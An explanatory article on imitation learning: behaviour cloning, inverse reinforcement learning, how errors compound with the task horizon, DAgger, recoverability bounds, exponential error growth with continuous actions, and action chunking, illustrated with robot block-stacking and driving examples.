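# Inverse reinforcement learning and compounding error in imitation learning

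## Copying an expert's actions and inferring its reward

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or computer program learns a skill from recordings of an expert. The expert may be a person, a hand-written controller or another trained program. Engineers use it for tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to express as a formula, such as driving in traffic or handling objects. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish reproducing how an expert solves a task from finding out why the expert acts that way. The simplest way to reproduce the "how" is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a program to the recorded actions. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the "why". An algorithm uses the recordings to infer a reward function, a numerical score that the expert seems to pursue,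 and further training then produces a program that scores well on it. Strictly, the name covers only the inference of the reward, but people commonly use it for the whole procedure.

A robot trained by behaviour cloning copies an expert's actions, but it will sometimes get one slightly wrong. The error can carry it into a situation the expert never showed, where its next action is more likely to be wrong. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the recordings and those the robot reaches. In compounding error, early mistakes cause later ones, so the total loss can grow faster than linearly with the length of the task. *Learning from Guided Play* (Ablett, Chan and Kelly, 2022) describes adversarial imitation learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which a classifier supplies the reward, as a popular alternative that reduces distribution shift. The paper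 also reports robot tasks on which a standard version of this method did worse than cloning.

### A block-stacking task

In one of the tasks that Ablett and colleagues simulated, a robot arm must grasp a blue block in a tray and stack it on a green one. The blocks and the gripper can start anywhere above the tray, so replaying one memorised sequence of movements will not work.

The usual mathematical model for such a task is a Markov decision process, which Santana (2025) explains for beginners in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. Time runs in discrete steps. The *state* s contains everything needed to choose an action and predict what happens next, which here means the arm's joint angles and velocities, the gripper's opening and the positions of both blocks. A camera image may show only part of the state, since the gripper can hide a block. The *action* a is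 a small change in the gripper's position together with a command to open or close it. After each action the environment moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance because a block may slip.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For a robot arm with continuous movements, the policy is typically a neural network that maps each state to the mean of a normal distribution over actions, from which the robot samples its action.

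The *reward* r(s, a) is a number attached to a state and an action. A simple choice for stacking is 1 for every step in which the blue block rests on the green one with the gripper open, and 0 for every other step. The *horizon* H is the number of time steps in one attempt, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the attempt. Suppose that H is 100 and that the arm finishes the stack at step 60. If the stack stands until the end, the return is 40. Since chance plays a part, the figure of interest for a policy is its expected return,

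J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ].

The *performance gap* is the expert's expected return minus the learner's. If the expert always earns 40, and the learner earns 40 in half of its attempts and nothing in the rest, the learner's expected return is 20 and the gap is also 20. Both returns are measured in true reward, which describes what people want from the robot, even if the learner trained on a different reward.

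Many papers replace the fixed horizon H with a discount factor γ below 1 and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. A constant reward of 1 per step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In formulas, 1/(1 − γ) plays much the same role as H.

The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Suppose the open gripper surrounds the blue block at step 30. Closing it leads to a finished stack at step 60, so the value of closing is 40. Moving away empty delays the stack by ten steps if the policy then returns the gripper straight to the block, so the value is 30. If the policy never returns it, the value is 0. How much a mistake reduces the return therefore depends heavily on what the robot does next.

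Last comes the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair over an attempt:

ρ(s, a) = P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + … + P(s_H = s, a_H = a).

The entries of the occupancy measure ρ add up to H. (With continuous states and actions, ρ is a density, and integrals replace the sums.) The expected return is the sum of each entry times the reward of its pair, J(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every possible reward, including a true reward that nobody has written down, so the expert's occupancy measure is a sensible target for a learner that has no reward.

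### Fitting actions to states

Demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a computer records the state and the chosen action at every step. Fifty demonstrations of 100 steps each yield 5,000 state-action pairs.

Behaviour cloning treats these pairs as a supervised learning problem, with the state s as the input and the expert's action a as the correct answer. For continuous actions, Santana gives squared error as a common measure of the mismatch. Training adjusts the network's parameters step by step to reduce the average of ‖a − μ(s)‖² over all recorded pairs, where μ(s) is the network's output in state s. If the set of actions is finite, training raises the probability that the policy gives to the expert's choice.

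The method trains a policy using only the demonstrations. It requires no reward function or simulator, and the robot can stay switched off during training. The loss covers only states that the expert visited and treats each state-action pair separately, so it doesn't account for where the arm would end up after an error. A two-millimetre deviation adds the same amount to the loss in free space, where it is harmless, as it does beside the block, where it may spoil the grasp.

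In the late 1980s, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* applied this approach to driving, training a small neural network to steer a converted van using images from a camera and a laser range finder. The network learned from 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the steering that would bring the vehicle back to the centre of the road. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of a university campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau's 1991 follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, instead trained the network on live camera images and a human driver's steering. After about five minutes of training, the network drove at up to 20 miles per hour.

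Pomerleau had already warned in the first paper that the training data must include recoveries from mistakes as well as accurate driving, but a competent driver stays in the middle of the road and so never demonstrates a recovery. He therefore shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in 25-centimetre steps, and corrected the steering for each shift. This works because geometry determines the right correction for a displaced van. It is hard to see how a formula could similarly turn a recording of a successful grasp into one of a dropped block and the right way to pick it up again.

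### Fitting a reward and training on it

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same demonstrations but looks for a reward under which the expert does better than other policies. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, then trains a policy to get a high return under that reward. The arm makes an attempt, the learned reward scores each step, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to higher returns. Many methods alternate between the two stages and adjust the reward whenever a new policy scores as well as the expert.

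The learner normally needs extensive access to the robot or a simulator for this, as well as the demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that reinforcement learning requires thousands or millions of steps of practice. But four of the five papers they review under inverse reinforcement learning train from fixed data without any interaction. The adversarial methods, which they classify separately, mostly do interact. A policy trained without interaction gets no practice in the real environment before deployment.

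The procedure yields a reward function in addition to a policy, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents this as an advantage when conditions change. Even slightly more noise in the effects of actions is likely to make a learned policy unusable, but the reward function still applies. If the gripper's pads wear smooth, the arm may have to grasp differently, but the goal is still to stack the block. This advantage depends on the inferred reward describing the task correctly, which demonstrations alone cannot guarantee.

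Ng and Russell (2000) ran into this difficulty in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which set out three algorithms for the problem. Any observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes every policy optimal. A less trivial example is a reward of 1 for every step in which the blue block is off the tray. An expert who lifts the block as early as possible and then stacks it earns the maximum, but so does a policy that lifts the block and holds it in the air until time runs out. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that prefers one that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

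Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that does not need the true reward. They remarked that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. They assumed instead that the true reward is a weighted sum of known state features, R(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w of limited size. For stacking, the features might record whether the blue block is off the tray and whether it is on the green one. A policy's expected return is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature. These totals summarize the policy more coarsely than the occupancy measure does.

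Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weights that maximize the expert's lead over the best policy on the list. If that lead is at most a small number ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and starts another round. At the end, some mixture of the listed policies has feature totals within ε of the expert's. Whatever the true weights are, the mixture's expected return is then also within ε of the expert's, even if the algorithm never found those weights. This guarantee requires the features to cover everything the true reward depends on. If the feature for "blue on green" is missing, a policy that holds the block in the air can match the expert on all the remaining features.

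Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a 128 by 128 grid, where it came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than several direct copying rules needed. The comparison somewhat favored their method, which could use an exact solver and a model of how the grid responded to every action, while the simplest copying rule moved at random in any state without a recorded expert action. In a driving simulator, the method reproduced five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration each, including a style of hitting as many cars as possible. A person chose each final policy by inspection, and the performance gap could not be measured because these styles had no true reward.

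Neither experiment directly examined recovery from mistakes, which had troubled Pomerleau and is now much of the argument for learned rewards. The argument is that a policy trained on a learned reward makes its own mistakes during training and can learn to correct them. This requires both a good reward and successful optimisation. If the blue block slips out of the gripper during practice, the reward has to favour picking it up again over leaving it, and the arm has to try picking it up often enough to learn to do so.

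## How small mistakes compound when actions are copied

Behaviour cloning gives the arm no such practice. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the performance gap can then grow with the square of the horizon. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, one error does not affect the next prediction, so a program with error rate ε makes about Hε errors in H predictions (Barnes, *Introduction to Imitation Learning*).

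### The quadratic bound

Assume that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and that the true reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so a bad step loses at most 1 unit of reward. Let ε_t be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's in the state the expert reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of ε₁ to ε_H. Engineers can estimate ε by testing the clone on demonstrations held out of training.

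In *Behavioral Cloning*, Sokolov (2018) proves the bound by separating attempts in which the clone has already made a mistake from those in which it has not. We can imagine that the expert and the clone start in the same state and meet the same chance events.

1. Until their first disagreement, both pass through the same states and earn the same rewards. The clone's first mistake therefore happens in a state that the expert also reached, and the probability that it comes at step i is at most ε_i.
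2. The probability that the clone has made a mistake by step t is then at most ε₁ + … + ε_t.
3. After a mistake, the clone may lose up to 1 at every step. Its expected loss at step t is therefore no larger than the probability in line 2.
4. None of these probabilities exceeds ε₁ + … + ε_H, which equals Hε. Adding up the losses over H steps gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ H · Hε = εH²,

where π* is the expert's policy and π̂ the clone's.

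The bound εH² contains two factors of H because the clone can go wrong on any of H steps, and a single mistake can spoil up to H steps. Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, gives a shorter proof. Over one expert attempt, the clone disagrees with the expert on Hε steps on average, and each disagreement can spoil at most H steps. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum in the longer proof comes to εH(H + 1)/2, about half the bound.

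Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the loss is this large. In Janson's version, an attempt begins in state s₀, where action a₁ leads to s₁ and action a₂ leads to s₂. Each step in s₁ earns 1, and the other two states earn nothing. The expert chooses a₁ at the start and then a₂ in s₁, which keeps it there and earns H − 1 in total. The clone copies the expert perfectly in s₁, but at the start it chooses a₂ with probability Hε. If it does, it stays in s₂ for the rest of the attempt, because it keeps choosing a₂ there, where the expert would have chosen a₁.

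This clone loses εH(H − 1) steps on average. Its error rate on the expert's states is still only ε, because the start is one step out of H and the expert never visits s₂. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the clone takes the wrong turn in 10% of attempts and loses 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 steps on average, just under the bound of 10.

The example rules out a better bound based on ε alone, but it doesn't show that cloning would produce such a policy. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that cloning matches the expert on this task after a single demonstration. The demonstration includes the right first action, and a clone that repeats that action never reaches s₂.

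### A vehicle that leaves the track

A vehicle earns 1 for every step it spends on a track. At each step it steers wrongly with probability ε = 0.001, and one wrong turn puts it off the track for good. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), because t − 1 correct steps must precede it, and it costs the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Rajaraman and colleagues use this reasoning to explain the quadratic growth. The expected number of lost steps is

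Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (H − t + 1) = H − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε,

with the sum running from t = 1 to H. If the vehicle instead returns to the track after one step, each mistake costs 1 and the expected loss is εH. The figures below are arithmetic from these two formulas, not measurements.

| Horizon H | Chance of at least one mistake | Steps lost if the vehicle never returns | Steps lost if it returns after one step |
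|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 368 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 1,136 | 2 |

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 nearly quadruples the loss for the vehicle that never returns, because it has twice as many chances to leave the track and each departure loses about twice as many steps. Between 1,000 and 2,000 the loss only triples, because most attempts have already failed and each extra step adds roughly one lost step. The quadratic growth applies while Hε is small, and the total can never exceed H. For the vehicle that returns, doubling the horizon always doubles the loss. Both vehicles steer equally well on the track, so the difference in their losses comes entirely from what happens after a mistake.

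A mistake can have this effect even if it isn't permanent. Sokolov describes a sequence-labelling example from Kääriäinen, in which a program labels items 0 or 1 and bases each label on the previous one. All the correct labels are the same, but at each step the program switches to the other label with probability ε. Every later label is then wrong until a second switch undoes the first. Substituting ε = 0.001 into Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong labels in a sequence of 100 and 17.7 in a sequence of 200. These totals are almost as high as if the program never switched back, because a second switch is too rare to help much.

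### Recoverability

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure how costly a single mistake can be with the recoverability parameter

μ = max over s, a, t of ( Q*_t(s, π*(s)) − Q*_t(s, a) )₊.

Here π*(s) is the expert's action in state s, and Q*_t(s, a) is the action-value function from step t onwards, with the expert in control of every later step. The plus sign replaces a negative difference with zero, since another action may turn out better than the expert's. μ is the largest expected loss that one action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, so it is small when the expert can largely recover from any single mistake.

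If a vehicle that leaves the track can never return, μ equals H, because a wrong turn on the first step loses the reward for the whole attempt. If the expert can return the vehicle after one step, μ is 1. In the block-stacking task, moving the empty gripper away and straight back reduced the return by 10. But if some movement can knock the block off the tray and out of reach, that movement loses the whole return of 40. μ is then at least 40, however rarely anyone makes that movement, because μ is a maximum over every state, action and step.

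A small μ is not enough to protect a clone, because the clone runs without an expert to take over after a mistake. Suppose that in the three-state example a₁ leads from s₂ back to s₁. An expert in s₂ would lose one step, but the clone keeps choosing a₂ and loses the entire attempt. It still incurs the full quadratic loss, even though recovery is easy, because its training data contained no examples of returning from s₂ to s₁.

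*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the learner must also act correctly in the states it reaches itself. If its probability of disagreeing with the expert in those states, averaged over the steps, is ε′, the performance gap is at most μHε′.

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. The learner controls the first t steps of an attempt and the expert controls the rest, so the policy is the expert's at t = 0 and the learner's at t = H. Raising t by one changes who acts at a single step, in a state that the learner has reached, with the expert in charge afterwards. This matters only if the two disagree in that state, in which case the expected return falls by at most μ. Adding up all H replacements bounds the total loss by μHε′. One factor of H remains because a mistake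 can happen at any step, but μ has replaced the other factor of H, which counted the steps that a mistake could spoil.

In this proof, the limit on how much a mistake can hurt performance needs to hold only in states the learner reaches. A disastrous action in a state it never reaches therefore does not invalidate the guarantee, although it would raise μ as Foster and colleagues define it. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) similarly advises reading the horizon in the quadratic bound as the time over which one mistake can have effects, which may be much shorter than the task.

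### DAgger

Cloning reduces ε, the error rate in the expert's states, but the better bound requires a small ε′. Ross and Bagnell's first solution was to train a separate policy for each step. The policy for step 1 learns from ordinary demonstrations. For step 2, the first policy takes the first action, then the expert takes over, and the expert's next action becomes training data for the second policy. Each policy learns in the states that earlier policies reach, including those they reach by mistake. However, a 1,000-step task needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another.

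Ross and colleagues replaced this with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which trains a single policy for all steps. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and supervised learning fits a first policy to the recordings.
2. The current policy controls the robot for one or more attempts.
3. For every state reached in those attempts, the expert gives the action that the expert would have taken. The computer records this answer, but the robot does not carry it out.
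4. The new state-action pairs join all the earlier ones, and supervised learning fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a chosen number of rounds. The engineers then keep the policy that performs best in a separate test.

If the learner drifts towards the edge of a road, DAgger adds the expert's instruction to steer back to the training data. Pomerleau had to create such examples by shifting camera images, which required a geometric formula, whereas DAgger collects them wherever the learner goes wrong. Keeping the old data stops the new policy from forgetting earlier situations. In a variant, the expert also controls the robot for some steps in early rounds, because a poor first policy may otherwise fill the data with states that later policies never visit.

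The guarantee comes from online learning theory, which studies programs that must choose a policy before they see the next batch of data. Under suitable conditions on the loss, repeatedly fitting a policy to all past data is "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. In DAgger, each new batch comes from the states that the current policy reached. If one policy could fit the expert's answers in all the batches, the policies that DAgger trained must have done nearly as well on average in their own states, so at least one of them has a small ε′. Bagnell notes that this can fail only if the collected data become too hard for any available policy to fit.

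Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that karts can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering, and a linear formula converted a small image of the screen into a steering command five times a second. More demonstrations did not improve the clone, because the person's laps were nearly identical and contained almost no recoveries. Bagnell says the clone failed three or four times per lap. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 labels in each round. After five rounds its kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did.

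The expert in their second game, Super Mario Bros., was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed Mario standing right against one. The clone often got stuck in that position, and additional demonstrations did not help. DAgger's early policies also ran into obstacles, but the planner then labelled those states, and later policies learned to get free. The best of them covered an average distance of about 3,000 on stages that were typically 4,200 to 4,300 long.

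DAgger helped much less with handwriting recognition. A program read each word letter by letter, using its previous guess to help identify the next letter. It got 83.6% of characters right when trained with the correct previous letter, which corresponds to cloning, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. Errors probably compounded little in this task, because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input and the words average about eight letters.

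### What DAgger guarantees and what it costs

For an expert with one definite action per state, Foster and colleagues give the bound

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ μH · log|Π| / n.

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor." Π is the set of policies that training can choose from, assumed to be finite and to include the expert's policy, and |Π| is its size. The expert labels n attempts, with a label at each of the H steps, and μ is the recoverability parameter.

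The ratio log|Π|/n replaces ε′. A rough argument for fixed data explains its form. A policy that errs with probability p on each example agrees with the expert on n independent examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). The probability that at least one of |Π| candidates this bad agrees with the expert on all n examples is therefore at most |Π| · e^(−pn), which becomes small once p exceeds roughly log|Π|/n. A larger set of candidates requires more data, but squaring its size only doubles the logarithm. DAgger's data change from round to round, so its proof also needs the online-learning argument.

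The corresponding bound for a clone that minimises its number of wrong actions has H² in place of μH. By these bounds, if μ stays at 1 and the horizon doubles, DAgger needs twice as many labelled attempts to keep the same gap and the clone needs four times as many. (Training the clone with a logarithmic loss narrows this difference in some settings, while continuous actions can make cloning much worse.)

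The expert must supply nH labels in total. In the kart experiment, 20 rounds of 1,000 labels at five per second come to about 67 minutes of steering. Recording the same number of demonstration steps would take a person just as long, but DAgger also requires the expert to remain available between rounds of training and to choose actions for a vehicle that does not respond to them. The vehicle must also actually make its mistakes, which is harmless in a game but may not be on a road. Foster and colleagues observe that access to an expert during training is costly or infeasible in many applications. A planning program can label 100,000 game states, but this requires already having a program that performs the task.

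When each round contains only a few attempts, the formal guarantee from Ross and colleagues requires on the order of μ²H² rounds. For μ = 1 and H = 1,000, that is about a million rounds, ignoring constants, whereas in their experiments the kart stayed on its track after 15. They expected that a more refined analysis would lower the requirement.

Expert labels also cannot remove the quadratic loss from every task. If μ equals H, the bound for DAgger is no better than the one for cloning. Rajaraman and colleagues proved a more general limit for tasks with a finite number of states, |S|. For any learner, even one that can query the expert throughout N attempts, there is a task on which the expected loss is of order |S|H²/N. Cloning already achieves that order when the expert is deterministic. In the tasks used to prove this limit, the learner is likely to meet states it never visited during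 training. It doesn't know what the expert would do there or where any action leads, and a wrong choice makes it fail for the rest of the attempt.

DAgger corrects distribution shift without a reward, so it is the natural comparison for inverse reinforcement learning. Throughout training, a DAgger expert labels the states the learner reaches with the correct actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, the expert provides only the original demonstrations, and the learner corrects its mistakes by practicing with a reward learned from them.

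## When cloning errors stay small and when they grow exponentially

Foster and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, cloning's performance gap grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically, without any expert labels beyond the original demonstrations. For robots with continuous actions, however, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself.

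### Counting spoiled attempts instead of wrong actions

Foster and colleagues train the clone with the logarithmic loss, which adds up log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded state-action pairs. The loss is small when the clone gives the expert's actions a high probability. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the total over one demonstration measures how likely the clone would be to choose that entire sequence of actions. Training therefore fits the clone to whole attempts, which the proof also works with.

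Let p be the probability that the clone disagrees with a deterministic expert at least once during an attempt. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, the two act identically until their first disagreement, so p is the same whichever of them is in control. The clone can lose reward only in attempts with a disagreement, and it loses at most R in each, where R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn. The performance gap is therefore at most R · p.

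The demonstrations bound p directly, so there is no need to estimate the error rate per step and multiply it by H, as the older analysis did. The earlier argument for eliminating poor candidates works for whole attempts as well as for single actions, so p falls to roughly log|Π|/n, however long each demonstration is. For example, a clone that takes a wrong turn in 10% of its attempts has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of agreeing with 50 full demonstrations.

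This elimination argument works even for a clone trained to minimise its number of wrong actions, provided that every candidate is deterministic and training finds a perfect fit. If training stops slightly short of the best fit, the extra factor of H can return. With the logarithmic loss, a shortfall adds only R times its size to the bound. The full guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

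J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The table gives the rates Foster and colleagues derived for the performance gap, omitting constants and minor logarithmic factors. K is log|Π|, and K₁ is the logarithm of the largest number of candidates at any single step. The variance σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected return, and μ̃ extends the recoverability parameter μ to count actions better than the expert's as well as worse ones.

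| Expert and learner | Total reward at most R | Reward up to 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, one policy for all steps | R · K/n | H · K/n |
| Deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | H · R · K₁/n | H² · K₁/n |
| Random expert, worst case | R · √(K/n) | H · √(K/n) |
| Random expert with variance σ² | √(σ² · K/n) + R · K/n | √(σ² · K/n) + H · K/n |
| Random expert with limited μ̃ | not applicable | μ̃ · √(H · K/n) + H · K/n |

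A neural network that uses the same mapping from states to actions at every step belongs in the top row. If each step has its own policy, the learner can't learn anything about step 11 from a demonstration of step 10, and error grows quadratically again.

It also comes back in a different form when the expert acts at random. The learner then has to estimate probabilities, and these estimates improve only with the square root of the amount of data. With a reward at every step, doubling the horizon takes four times as many demonstrations to keep the gap H · √(K/n) constant. Foster and colleagues proved that in the worst case no algorithm avoids this, even one that can question the expert during training. If no single action matters much, so that μ̃ stays constant as H grows, twice as many demonstrations are enough.

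DAgger loses much of its advantage in the top row. On some problems with only two states, two actions and a recoverability parameter of 1, every algorithm has a gap of at least order H/n, even with access to the expert. Interactive labels still help when each step needs its own policy, and they can help when part of the expert's behaviour is too complicated to learn. For example, Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but its second is simple, and DAgger succeeds by learning to correct a poor first action.

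### What the experiments could show

All the rates in the table assume that the set of candidates contains the expert's policy. The linear rate also requires that K does not grow with the horizon. (How an imperfect fit affects the result depends on how one measures the misfit.)

The experiments satisfied the main assumption by giving the clone the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert exactly. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk by moving its joints. The expert was a small network trained by reinforcement learning, and the clone started from new random weights. BeamRider, an Atari game with nine possible actions, used a larger image-processing network in the same way. Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's average return at about 1. For a given number of demonstrations,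 the gap between the expert's and the clone's returns hardly changed with the horizon in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer demonstrations may have helped in BeamRider because they contain more state-action pairs. A gap that stays constant with the rescaled rewards would grow linearly with the horizon under the original ones.

In two other tasks, the gap grew with the horizon. It increased with the length of the sequence when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, and it increased slightly when a car had to avoid obstacles on a grid. Longer bracket sequences require a more complex expert. Foster and colleagues estimated the expert's complexity from the size of its network's weights, and this estimate rose steeply with the horizon for the brackets but only mildly for the car. This fits the theory, since K has to grow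 with the difficulty of the task, but the size of the weights is only an indirect measure of K.

Spencer and colleagues had raised a broader doubt about such tests in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021). They found that plain cloning did very well on the benchmarks commonly used to compare imitation methods. They thought the tasks were too simple, and the expert too easy for the learner to represent, to reproduce the compounding seen on real robots, so they called for new benchmarks. The same doubt applies to the Walker2d test, where the clone was built to match its expert. The result supports the theory under its own assumptions, but it doesn't show how often those assumptions hold when a person steers a robot arm.

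### Two systems that no simple clone can control

Simchowitz and colleagues chose conditions that look favourable to cloning. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so its action changes gradually with the state. The system is *exponentially stable* both when the expert is in control and when the controls stay at zero, which means that the effect of a small push decays at least exponentially over time.

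The core of their proof is a pair of systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each state has two coordinates, x and y, and each action has two parts, u and v. For one choice of the construction's free parameter, the next state (x′, y′) is

System 1: x′ = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, y′ = −0.75x + v

System 2: x′ = −0.875x + 0.75y + u, y′ = v.

When u and v are zero, both systems settle back to x = y = 0. System 1 does so because a positive x drives y below zero, and the negative y then pulls x back.

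The demonstrations for this pair of systems start at x = 0. In both systems the expert chooses u = −0.75y and v = 0, which keeps x at zero. The two sets of recordings are identical, and neither shows how the expert reacts when x is nonzero. A clone that copies the demonstrated actions must still react to nonzero x in some way. Any smooth policy is approximately linear near zero, so we can write the clone's action as u = ax − 0.75y for some number a. The y terms cancel, leaving x′ = (1.5 + a)x in system 1 and x′ = (a − 0.875)x in system 2.

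The experts remove the deviation in one step, using a = −1.5 in system 1 and a = 0.875 in system 2. The clone has no information about which system it is in, and no single value of a makes the deviation shrink in both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, lets the deviation grow by almost 19% per step in either system. Not reacting at all (a = 0) lets it grow in system 1, because copying the expert's response to y has cancelled the term through which the system corrected itself.

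A clone that starts at exactly x = 0 would never deviate. The full construction therefore includes a second region of starting states, in which the expert's action follows an unknown smooth curve. From n demonstrations the learner can only approximate the curve, with an error εₙ that shrinks as n increases. That error becomes a deviation in x at the next step. Leaving out constants, the resulting performance gap is at least

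min( 1.05^H · εₙ , 1/(ML²) ),

where L and M limit how sharply the clone's action and its slope can change. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The second term is a ceiling. The clone could keep the system stable by departing from the demonstrated actions, but this would itself cost about that much.

If the system may be unstable without the expert and the state has enough dimensions, the error can double at every step until it reaches its maximum. This holds whatever kind of policy the learner uses.

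These bounds also apply to inverse reinforcement learning that uses only recorded demonstrations, because the proof restricts the learned policy and makes no assumption about how the algorithm found it. They hold even for an algorithm that is given the true reward, since the reward is the same in both systems and can't distinguish them. The learner lacks information about how the system responds to its actions. Given the dynamics, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable. Interaction with the real environment can supply some of this information. In the example, observing x after a single deviation would be enough to identify the system.

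Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated version of their construction. During training with squared error, the clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when it controlled the system rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damped them out.

### Why the two results are compatible

The linear bound depends on the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's. If the actions are "left" and "right", a good clone can match the expert exactly in nearly every state. If the action is a steering angle, a clone that chooses 12.01 degrees where the expert chose 12 counts as disagreeing. Such a clone disagrees somewhere in practically every attempt, so p is almost 1 and the bound R · p guarantees only that the clone can't lose more than the entire reward.

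Simchowitz and colleagues measure the distance between the two actions instead. They illustrate the difference with learning a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 from n exact samples. The learner can get within about 1/n of the curve on average, but in the worst case its prediction is exactly right with probability zero. An engineer could divide the steering range into finitely many settings to make exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors could then compound exponentially. Foster and colleagues' bound for a finite set of candidates is still correct, but the unknown curve in the lower bound can take infinitely many shapes.

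The exponential result shows that, in the worst case, some smooth, stable systems make every simple clone's error grow exponentially. It doesn't show that this happens with all robots. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, the clone's gap did not grow exponentially.

### Random and long-sighted policies

The lower bound for stable systems applies to policies that choose an action from the current state alone, vary smoothly with it and add either no random noise or the same noise in every state. A policy outside this class can do better. In the example, the clone could pick a = −1.5 or a = 0.875 at random at each step. The right choice removes the deviation immediately and the wrong one more than doubles it, but the chance of ten wrong choices in a row is only 1 in 1,024. When x is zero, both choices give the expert's action, so the policy still matches the demonstrations.

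Diffusion policies, which are networks that refine random noise into an action over several passes, can represent random choices of this kind. Engineers usually adopt them because people demonstrate the same task in different ways. On the constructed system, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than ordinary cloning, even though the expert always acted the same way. Executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the error further.

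In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one state and carries out several of them before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why this can prevent compounding. While they run, the actions do not depend on the current state, so a harmful reaction such as the wrong a cannot amplify a deviation, and the system's own stability shrinks it. They prove that with long enough chunks, the clone's squared error when it controls the system is at most a constant times its squared error on the demonstrations, for any horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the system's stability and the policy's sensitivity. The proof assumes that the system is stable without feedback from the policy,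 and that the planned actions would keep it stable if it behaved as the policy implicitly predicts.

Many robot arms roughly meet the first condition because the policy chooses where the gripper should go and a fast low-level controller steers the arm there. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated tool-hanging task. They trained clones on 100 demonstrations from a deterministic expert with access to the full state. The clones differed only in how many future actions they predicted, and the researchers varied how many of those actions each clone executed before taking a new observation. Executing slightly longer chunks drastically raised the success rate, while the number of predicted actions had a weaker and less lasting effect. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking ruined the clone's performance.

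*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most of chunking's benefit to how it handles demonstrations in which the next action depends on the past as well as on the current state. For example, a person demonstrating a task may pause, line up a part several times or follow a plan. A policy given only the latest two camera frames has no record of how long it has paused, so it may pause forever. It may also switch back and forth between two reasonable plans, whereas executing a long chunk commits it to one of them.

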